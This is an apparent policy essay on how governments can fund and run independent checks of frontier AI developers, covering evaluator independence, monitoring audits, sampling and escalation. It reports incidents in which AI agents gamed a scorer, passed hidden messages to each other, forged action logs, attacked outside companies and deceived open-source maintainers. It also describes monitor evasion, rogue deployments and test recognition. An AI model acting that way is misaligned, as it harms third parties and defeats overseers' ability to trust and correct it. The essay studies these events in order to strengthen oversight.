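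Fire insurers set a precedent in 1894, when they backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. They wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they want strict tests. But he expects AI developers' customers to demand too little safety, because a rogue AI agent might attack a company that has never bought anything from the agent's developer.

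Weil accepts that insurance would underprice extreme catastrophes. Suppose an insurer has $10bn. A 1% yearly chance of a $1bn loss costs it $10m a year on average, and its premium will reflect that. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $1tn loss would cost society $100m a year on average. But the insurer cannot lose more than its $10bn, so it expects to pay only $1m a year, and its premium reflects only 1% of the expected loss to society.

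He would therefore keep public oversight of these risks, make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. Precautions against smaller losses, such as better containment, would probably also make catastrophes less likely, but catastrophes are the main reason to inspect frontier developers, so the gap is serious.

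Other writers doubt that insurers could do the job even for smaller losses. Another essay published by the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers are unlikely to model many of the most significant AI risks accurately, or to persuade clients to take meaningful precautions. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, insurers often cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a way to verify customers' safeguards. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had records of losses, and charged more where they were unsure.

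Defenders of IVOs say the state can control conflicts of interest through the licence. Fathom wants licensed verifiers to follow rules on conflicts and financial independence that would not bind an unlicensed auditor hired by a developer. In Fortune (2026), Fathom's Andrew Freedman and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare IVOs with the independent bodies that check aircraft, drug trials and company accounts. The comparison with accounts supports Weil's argument as much as theirs, because companies pay the accountants who audit them.

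The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, largely follows the defenders' approach. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), an under secretary would license and oversee IVOs, and every very large frontier developer would have to retain one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it would use the expertise of competing specialists without writing detailed technical standards into law.

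The Gujarat results support Weil's diagnosis, because 29% of audits there were false even though the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors. They give less support to his remedy, because auditors became more honest without any insurer when someone other than the audited firm chose, paid and back-checked them. A state could do the same with IVOs, though it would still need its own experts to oversee them. Compulsory insurance could be a useful addition for ordinary losses.

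### A clearinghouse and conditions for evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay a fee, which would fund accredited auditors and help new ones enter the market. A developer would then help pay for its audit without choosing the auditor.

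This resembles the Gujarat rules, except that participation is voluntary. A developer that expects bad audit results can stay out, so a government would do better to make the fee and the audits compulsory for the largest companies. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool the money for evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed this idea. A similar plan in Tech Policy Press would have an independent manager run the fund and would admit only assessors with a good record and strong security.

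Evaluators have also set out what they need from developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. A developer may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
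- Each developer admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The developer has a limited time to request redactions, and only for reasons such as security and privacy.
- Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
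- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

These conditions would remove much of a developer's control over access and publication. But a developer could meet all five and still choose the most lenient evaluators. A government could write the conditions into law and choose the evaluators itself. Some signatories work for organisations that could get more work from embedding, though they know from experience how a developer can obstruct them.

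### Independence from the government

When a state takes the choice of evaluator away from developers, its own officials gain influence over the findings, and they may also want a favourable result.

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that staff at CAISSI, formally an independent division of the US Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request has raised concern about the centre's independence. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

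Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. He thinks this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

The informality is probably more worrying than the White House's interest. Congress can ask for the letters and minutes that a formal arrangement produces, but a phone call may leave no record. A manager who learns in such a call that a finding would be unwelcome might soften the finding without being ordered to.

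In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. If the request to report to the White House was as recent as the former officials suggested, it probably did not cause the halt. But outsiders now have no new reports to compare with what the administration says and does.

It is reasonable to hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre prominence and money. Because developers cooperate with the centre voluntarily, a company might ignore a small Commerce Department office but would hesitate to refuse the president's staff. However, the benefit would last only as long as the president was interested.

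A law could preserve some of this benefit by requiring the centre to send its findings to the White House and congressional committees on the same day. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, putting the centre into statute would also help insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

A statute may protect the centre less than it would have a few years ago. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and it cites this as a reason to use private auditors under government oversight. *Slaughter* arose from the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

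### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory industry levy | Payment by the developer under inspection | Developers pay more and may demand a say in how officials spend it |
| Appointment by the state | Selection and repeat business | Officials can favour or punish a developer, which may cooperate less |
| Rotation | Loyalty that builds up over years | Each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems |
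| Cooling-off period | Hope of a job at the developer | Fewer people apply, or the state pays them while they wait |
| Fixed term for the head | Threat of dismissal by politicians | A poor head is hard to remove |
| Duty to publish | Suppression by a developer or the government | Officials spend time removing secrets, and some details could help attackers |
| More than one evaluator | Dependence on one organisation's judgement | More money, more of the developer's time and more scarce experts |

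Developers can afford a levy to fund the inspectorate. If five developers split the $61m cost estimated earlier, each would pay about $12m, which is less than 2.5% of revenue even for a company that earns $500m. The law should set the formula for the levy so that a developer cannot threaten to pay less after a bad report.

State appointment could make inspections more hostile. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. Evaluators then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. This is a loss, but a developer that chooses its own evaluator may cooperate willingly because it expects a favourable report.

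Rotating whole organisations is less attractive with so few evaluators. If an organisation needs six months to learn a developer's systems and leaves after three years, it spends a sixth of its time learning. American law requires a listed company to change its lead audit partner every five years but lets it keep the same accounting firm. An AI oversight body could similarly move individual inspectors between developers and keep the organisation in place.

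A cooling-off period might bar inspectors from joining any developer they had inspected in the past year. An inspector in a central laboratory may have tested all five developers' models, so the rule would exclude that person from the whole frontier industry. If ten people left each year and the state paid each about $195,000 to wait, the payments would total about $2m a year. A longer ban would cost more and would discourage engineers who want to serve for two years and then return to industry.

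A second evaluator may cost almost as much as the first, and their agreement can be less reassuring than it seems, because both may use the same methods, recruit from the same companies and depend on the same donors. It would help if they wrote their conclusions separately before comparing them.

These remedies do little if a developer can still replace an evaluator it dislikes. A state should therefore start by choosing and paying evaluators itself, then add back-checks.

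A fixed term for the public body's director helps only when someone holds the post. CAISSI still has only an acting director. The law could name a career deputy to take over during a vacancy, so that a government could not avoid the fixed term by leaving the post empty.

A duty to publish is probably the simplest protection against political interference, but it needs a deadline, or officials can delay an awkward report indefinitely. The body could also list each evaluation publicly when it begins, leaving out the name of an unreleased model if necessary. Journalists and legislators could then see that a report was overdue and ask for it.

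## Carrying out a check inside a developer

Evaluators inside a developer will get further by checking whether a specific claim the developer makes about its own safety is true. If they read logs without a claim to check, they could spend months without learning whether anything is wrong. The evaluator Apollo Research wants developers to let third parties examine their training runs or verify their safety claims, and OpenAI says the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim a test is meant to examine. Under similar guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI testing bodies, evaluators define their objectives, select evaluations that meet them, and only then design the detailed protocol.

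### From a claim to a finding

Suppose a developer claims in its safety framework that it monitors its internal agents and responds promptly to serious alerts. This is too vague to disprove, so the evaluators first ask for a more precise claim. The developer might then claim that its monitors cover 99% of agent activity and flag 80% of serious misbehaviour, and that a person reviews every serious alert within four hours. A developer that won't commit to any numbers probably hasn't measured them, which is itself worth reporting.

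Before they open any records, the evaluators write down what would support or refute each part of the claim. Otherwise they could easily explain away an awkward result later, especially since the developer's staff will have many explanations to offer.

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors cover 99% of activity | The monitor's records match a separate source, such as computing bills | Agents ran on machines for which the monitor has no records |
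| Monitors flag 80% of serious misbehaviour | The monitor flags at least 80% of harmful runs that the evaluators planted | It catches only the kinds of misbehaviour its builders expected |
| A person reviews serious alerts within four hours | Times in a random sample of alerts agree with what reviewers describe | Filters discard alerts before anyone reads them |

The evaluators then collect records and interview staff. They should ask for a complete index of agent runs and draw their own sample from it, because a developer that picks the sample can leave out the bad weeks without lying. In interviews, it is more useful to ask the engineers who handle alerts to go through the last five than to ask a manager how the procedure works. The evaluators can then look up those alerts in the logs.

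Next, the evaluators repeat some of the developer's tests, including a few chosen at random and the ones that mattered most to the last release decision. They need the same version of the model and the same *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. OpenAI points out that the harness can change how well a model performs, so the evaluators should rule out a difference in harness before they accuse the developer of misreporting.

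Repeating a test shows whether the developer reported it accurately, but if the test was badly designed, the repeat will be uninformative too, so the evaluators also run their own tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of just validating the ones the company selected, and to protect the auditors' measures against gaming. In this example, the evaluators might plant 400 simulated runs containing six kinds of misbehaviour and tell only one or two senior people at the company.

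If the monitor flags 260 of the 400, the finding could read: "The monitor caught 65% of planted runs, so the claim of 80% is false for these six kinds of misbehaviour. We did not test the monitoring of training runs. This finding lapses if the developer replaces the monitor." Before the report is final, the developer should have a chance to correct factual errors, such as counting a harmless planted run as misbehaviour.

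### How much a finding takes on trust

Readers also need to know how much of a finding rests on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) meant to show this. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

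The coverage claim shows roughly how the levels differ. An auditor who takes the 99% figure from the developer's dashboard is working at AAL-1. An auditor who recalculates it from computing records, and asks which teams are exempt and why, is closer to AAL-2. Ruling out that the company runs agents on a cluster it has hidden from the auditor would require AAL-4, which nobody can yet deliver.

The levels measure the strength of the audit, not the safety of the company. An AAL-2 audit could find far worse practices than an AAL-1 audit of a more careful company. Officials should therefore be suspicious of a developer that advertises its assurance level without the findings.

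### Monitoring, permissions and alignment

Few evaluators will have time to test every claim. In a September 2026 paper published by the research organisation GovAI, Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models.

To check monitoring, Charnock and colleagues suggest examining its coverage, its accuracy, and what happens after an alert. Coverage figures can mislead, because even a small gap is dangerous if it contains the riskiest work. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but its monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to more training and testing.

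A monitor's accuracy depends partly on whether it can read the agent's reasoning. In METR's experiments, access to the reasoning raised the average share of misbehaviour that monitors caught from 52% to 80%. The gain will disappear if models learn to leave signs of misbehaviour out of their written reasoning. Anthropic reported that a technical error made rewards depend partly on a model's reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Such an error could teach a model to write the reasoning that the scoring system rewards. An evaluator should check the training records for such errors.

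The handling of alerts is probably the least tested of the three. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the stages at which software summarises alerts and people review them. If a monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour but a later filter discards half of those cases, reviewers see only 40% of the misbehaviour.

Agents' permissions matter because monitoring sometimes fails. Developers can confine agents to a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and limit their tools, passwords and computing power. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic runs only some of its internal agents in sandboxes. An evaluator could list what each kind of agent can reach and ask who approved any access beyond what its work requires. The evaluator could also instruct a capable model to try to escape from a sandbox, and measure how long the developer takes to notice.

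A model is *aligned* if it pursues the aims its developer intends. Evaluators look for deception and for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final model won't be enough to detect scheming. It proposes *training-run assessments*, which examine intermediate versions of the model, the training tasks and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them. But its argument is sound, because training can hide a problem without removing it.

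An assessment can last for a fixed period, for as long as the evaluators need, or indefinitely. It can take place when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or without notice. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Until that is possible, they would accept regular visits of flexible length and a follow-up visit after such events.

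A fixed assessment period is easier to plan, but a developer can use up the time by answering slowly. Continuous assessment avoids this problem and lets evaluators return to test repairs, but it keeps scarce staff in one place. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the timing to the subject, with periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and automated monitoring for settings that change daily. This would save evaluators a lot of time.

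### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, David Rein, a METR staff member, attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring and security. He had substantial access to the relevant systems and information. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's staff answered his questions throughout.

Rein found several ways past the monitoring and suspected that roughly 5 to 20 basic flaws remained. Within a day, Anthropic fixed one of the flaws he reported. He concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but was much less likely to catch any particular attack. For example, a monitor that independently caught 30% of attacks would have a 97% chance of catching at least one attack out of ten, but would miss about seven on average.

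He also found that an agent could sometimes have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agent would have needed information that models usually can't guess, and Anthropic could easily have shut the deployment down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on his work, judged that internal agents at the participating companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

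Much of the reassurance came from the models being bad at planning attacks. Rein showed them 16 good and 16 bad ideas for subverting Anthropic's controls and asked which were which. The best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A human researcher scored about 90% on 12 of the questions. Rein wrote that a substantial part of his confidence in the monitoring depended on agents not knowing how it worked. That confidence is probably less justified now, because models have improved a lot since March and agents that work on a company's code may come across the code for its monitors.

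One person examined part of one company's system, and the exercise did not cover how staff handled alerts. His 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some of METR's staff saw a redacted version. METR says none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, although METR published more detail in May.

METR's three-week pilot at OpenAI, reported in October, also found new vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute attacks companies' internal monitors too, so at least one government body already does some of this work. Both of METR's exercises found flaws quickly, so if a similar exercise finds none, an official should doubt the evaluators' skill or access.

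### Six days at OpenAI

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside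 their task.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they kept going because they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked another company for information about this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up.

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They and the company agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

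METR's team planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company first gave the team about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out the limits of this data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The extra material significantly changed the report, which would otherwise have relied on a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence.

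To check whether the larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Any inspector can use this method where two sets of records describe the same events.

About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of an agent's actions. The examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR might have missed a more skilful forgery. Inspectors can't rely on a log that the agent could alter, and should compare it with records the agent could not reach.

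The team could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts itself, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data at one point and invented differences between two datasets at another. METR also thought the model's summaries might be too charitable to the agents. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them, though they saw no sign of this.

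The seven questions did not cover several things a government would want to know, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into its systems, and whether its repairs were adequate. METR also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators doing so would need to search the training data for similar incidents and would ideally test the effect of removing parts of it.

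Another limit was that METR's staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Neither visit clearly matches one of the assurance levels. The evaluators saw more internal material than they would in an ordinary AAL-1 audit, but they examined much less of the company than AAL-2 requires. At OpenAI, they also relied on the company's statement that it had not redacted the transcripts.

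### Testing safely

A checker can also cause an incident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing took action against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute had given seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with live internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

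In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer rejected it. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days.

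In September the AI Security Institute reported on Astra, this time using simulations to look for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Another simulation was more favourable to Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be right, because a model may behave well in most tasks and badly in a difficult hacking exercise. An official who saw only one result would misjudge how Astra compares with older models.

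The two July incidents had similar causes. In both, some agents had tasks that were impossible or seemed to be, and could reach systems they had no need to reach. UK AISI cautions that impossible tasks do not fully explain what happened, since some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to succeed. Anthropic and Meta also had models reach outside systems from misconfigured tests. A government laboratory that tests dangerous abilities should expect its own controls to fail at some point, and take precautions such as these:

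- Confirm that each task has a solution within the rules, unless the test is about how a model reacts to an impossible one.
- Block the internet by default. If a task needs outside software, copy it into the test environment or allow only the necessary addresses.
- Monitor runs as they happen, with software that can stop one automatically and a person on duty who can stop them all.
- Tell the model what is out of bounds, but assume it may ignore this. OpenAI says UK AISI's instructions named several systems as out of scope. The institute says it had not specifically told the agents to avoid misusing the internet or deceiving people.
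- Keep passwords and other credentials away from test machines, and decide beforehand who will contact anyone affected.
- Have someone outside the team review a serious incident. UK AISI said it intended to ask METR to do this.

UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is building live monitoring. However, tighter controls may make a test less realistic, and a model may then recognise more easily that it is being tested.

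### How many runs to review

UK AISI found misbehaviour in 10 of 122 runs, but the most serious events inside a developer are probably much rarer. If one occurs in 1 of every 10,000 agent runs, evaluators must review about 30,000 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance that at least one contains a serious event. Each run has a 0.9999 chance of being clean, so the chance that *n* runs are all clean is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed is three divided by the rate.

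Reviewers also miss some serious events. If such events occur in 1 of 10,000 runs and reviewers catch 80% of them, they will notice one in every 12,500 runs on average, so they will need about 37,500 runs for a 95% chance of noticing at least one. The 80% is an estimate. If it comes from a test in which evaluators planted 50 events and reviewers caught 40, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 66%, which would raise the number of runs needed to about 45,000. Events that an agent has tried to conceal would be harder to catch than planted ones, unless the evaluators conceal the planted ones equally well.

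Reading 30,000 runs at ten minutes each would take one person 5,000 hours, or about three years of work. Some transcripts from the Hugging Face incident would take far longer, so software has to do most of the reading. By comparison, the 34 flags in Astra's simulation amount to about 1 in 1,600 tasks, and at that rate 4,800 runs would be enough.

If reviewers find no serious events in a sample of 30,000 runs, that is fairly good evidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs contain one they would recognise. But a developer that ran a million agents a month could still have up to 100 serious events a month. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agents can access, which is another reason to check permissions as well as monitoring.

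The calculation also assumes that events are independent, which can be badly wrong when agents communicate. The 700 attackers at OpenAI came from the same set of experiments within a few days, and a sample from June could have included none of them. Evaluators should therefore sample from every week and every major use of agents, and search separately for known warning signs. The random sample estimates how common a problem is, while the targeted search is more likely to find a particular incident.

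### Models that recognise a test

Suppose an official thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always passes a test, and an unsafe one passes half the time. If the model passes once, the official can be 67% confident that it is safe, and after ten independent passes, 99.9% confident. These numbers assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

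Now suppose the unsafe model recognises a test 90% of the time and then behaves well. It will pass 95% of the tests. A single pass raises the official's confidence from 50% to only 51%, and ten passes raise it to about 63%. Even that last figure is optimistic, because the same clue might give away every test, in which case the later passes would add almost nothing.

Models do recognise tests. By the end of one stage of training, OpenAI's o3 mentioned in over 20% of cases that it might be in a test, and it may have recognised others without mentioning it. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described an agent it had put in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such an agent could probably tell that it was being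 tested.

Recognising a test is harmless unless the model acts differently as a result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of recognition, which suggests that some models do act differently. Charnock and colleagues also quote OpenAI's finding that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so in ways that even monitors built to detect this did not catch. This shows only that Astra can hide an ability on request. There is no good public measurement of how often current models do so unprompted.

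On 9 September OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable across settings. It told readers to consider the results alongside its findings on test awareness and the limits of its monitoring. A regulator should expect the same caution in every report that no failures were observed.

Mistaking a real situation for a test is also dangerous, because a model may then do things it would otherwise avoid. UK AISI could not determine to what extent Mythos 5 took its targets in July to be part of a fictional exercise.

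A failed test still shows that the model can misbehave in some conditions. To learn more from a pass, evaluators can build tests from real tasks in the developer's logs and compare the model's behaviour in the tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. If an agent never misuses a password in 5,000 tests but does so twice in 5,000 ordinary runs, chance could explain the difference. If it does so 20 times in the ordinary runs, the tests are almost certainly missing something, and the evaluators should rely on the ordinary runs.

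## Reporting findings and stopping unsafe work

Suppose evaluators find that a developer's monitor catches 65% of serious misbehaviour by its agents, not the 80% the developer claimed. If only the engineers who built the monitor learn of this, the executives deciding on the next release may still believe the 80% figure. If a minister learns of it but has not decided in advance how to respond, the finding may change little, as happened with the warnings to Crossrail's sponsors.

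### What a usable report contains

An official should be able to act on a report without having to ask its authors what they meant. It needs at least:

- each claim the evaluators tested, the result, and how confident they are in it;
- the model versions, systems and dates that the result covers, and the changes that would make it lapse;
- what the evaluators asked for and did not get;
- how much harm each weakness could do, including near misses;
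- what the developer should do, who is responsible, and by when;
- what happened to the recommendations in the previous report.

Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may press evaluators to leave a near miss out of a summary because it did no harm. Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a maintainer rejected it, so a list of only actual damage would have omitted the attempt.

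Different readers need different versions.

| Reader | What they get | What the evaluators leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible executive and technical staff | Every finding, with the steps to reproduce it | The names of staff who spoke in confidence |
| Board | The serious findings, overdue repairs, and any dispute with management | Most technical detail, unless the board asks for it |
| Regulator | The full report, the evidence, and a list of refused requests | Nothing |
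| Public | Methods, findings, limits on access, and recommendations | Listed secrets, and details that would help someone exploit an unrepaired flaw |

The evaluators should write the board's version of their findings themselves, because managers who summarise criticism of their own work tend to soften it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) also proposes recording each important decision, such as a release, before anyone acts on it. A supervisor would read the full record and the public would get a summary. The summary would name the person who overrode a warning but not the person who gave it, so that junior staff could object without risking their careers.

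Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter. A bare statement that an assessment took place could mislead readers, who may take it as a sign that the developer passed.

### Corrections, redactions and deadlines

A developer that has corrected the factual errors in a draft may still think 65% is good enough. It can argue this in a published reply, but it cannot make the evaluators agree.

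Developers have had wider rights than this. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. METR's broader risk report in May left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers could not tell where something was missing.

Even with narrower rights, someone must settle disputes over redactions. Khan (2026) calls for an adjudicator in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on an OpenAI proposal with the same title. Khan would also have the developer file an unredacted copy with the regulator, who could then check that the redacted version left out nothing important.

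Each redaction should be labeled with its reason, and any redaction that hides an unfixed flaw should expire. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and the same limit is reasonable here.

A timetable could look like this, though the exact numbers matter less than having some:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer and the regulator receive the draft at the same time |
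| 7 | The developer's time to correct facts and request redactions ends |
| 14 | The adjudicator settles disputes |
| 21 | The evaluators publish |
| 45 | The developer publishes which recommendations it accepts, who will carry them out and when, and why it rejects the rest |
| 90 | The evaluators test the repairs |

Sending the regulator the first draft makes it harder for the developer to negotiate a finding out of the report without the regulator knowing. Only the evaluators should be able to mark a serious recommendation as complete, and only after they have tested the repair. They should report a dangerous flaw on the day they find it, whatever the timetable.

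### Who hears next if nothing happens

METR's public account of its first visit to Anthropic describes no formal procedure for cases where the company declined to fix a flaw. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to the government. They don't specify what should trigger each step. Without agreed triggers, evaluators have to decide each time whether a problem is serious enough to justify a dispute with the company. The table lists some suggested triggers and adds a court to the bodies evaluators could go to.

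| Who decides | Trigger | Time to respond | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible executive | A finding contradicts a safety claim or reveals a serious weakness | 5 working days | Order a repair, restrict agents, delay a release |
| Board or its safety committee | The executive rejects a serious finding, misses the deadline or lacks the authority to act | 10 working days | Overrule management |
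| Regulator | The board leaves a serious danger in place, the developer obstructs the evaluators, or they suspect a breach of the law | 10 working days | Demand evidence, order a repair, fine the developer, stop the work |
| Court | The developer disobeys an order or challenges it | 3 working days if the order stops work | Enforce, change or cancel the order |

Some developers already have people who could take the first two steps. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee. These people help only if they can overrule the executives who want to launch.

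The steps could take several weeks, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. If people are in immediate danger, the evaluators should tell the executive and the regulator at once, and the regulator should respond within 24 hours. An evaluator also needs legal protection to go to the authorities alone if their organisation refuses to pass on a serious concern.

Developers may be less willing to invite evaluators who can report them to the government, so such reporting probably needs a law. A law can also set deadlines for officials. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill that would require developers to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it. The department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the gravest incidents, which would make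 a warning harder to suppress.

### Publication, "comply or explain" and hold points

The mildest response to a bad finding is only to publish it. Customers, investors and legislators then decide how to react, and officials gain no power they could abuse. A developer can also start publishing findings without waiting for anyone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat publication as a first step, followed by a contract that lets an outsider stop work, and then by a law.

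Publishing findings works best when bad publicity would lose the developer money, for instance just before it sells shares to the public. It is much weaker for a model used only internally, which has no customers to lose. If every developer's monitor misses a third of misbehaviour, publishing that fact won't lose any of them much business either.

Under *comply or explain*, the developer has to follow a recommendation or publish its reasons for not doing so. British listed companies have long applied their corporate governance code on this basis. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something similar. CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes, but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response.

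This suits most findings, because evaluators are sometimes wrong and the developer may know a better remedy. For example, evaluators might want agents cut off from the internet when access to a short list of approved sites would be safe enough. But a developer can write "we consider the risk acceptable" and carry on, so a regulator should be able to reject an explanation that offers no evidence.

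Khan accepts that disclosure, backed by liability for severe harm, can work for most of OpenAI's framework, but considers this approach weakest against catastrophes. Disclosure does not prevent a release that the evaluator warned against, and a later lawsuit does not undo the harm.

A hold point does prevent it, because work may not continue until the checker releases it. A state could place one at any of three stages:

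- *Training.* A hold here catches a problem before the developer has a finished model, but it can leave very expensive computers idle. Evaluators can test saved versions while training continues, and stop it only if a result crosses a limit set in advance.
- *Internal deployment.* This is the last chance to check a model before it can reach the company's code and training systems. The difficulty is defining when internal deployment begins, since ten engineers may try a model long before thousands of agents run on it.
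- *Release.* This stage is the easiest to define and police, but the model may already have been at work inside the company for months.

Hold points also give a developer a strong reason to cooperate, since it cannot proceed until the checker has finished. If hold points bind every developer, a careful one does not fall behind rivals that would otherwise skip the check.

One objection to holds is that delay can make people less safe as well as cost the developer money. A hold may delay an update that fixes a security flaw, or a model that would help hospitals find weaknesses in their networks. Fixes that add no new abilities should therefore be exempt.

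The agency is also likely to make mistakes. Suppose it reviews 30 models a year, one of which is dangerous. It catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, it will wrongly hold about three models a year and rightly hold fewer than one. This may still be worthwhile if the dangerous model could cause a catastrophe and most wrong holds last a week or two. But the public would mostly see the mistakes, so the agency needs a quick way to correct them.

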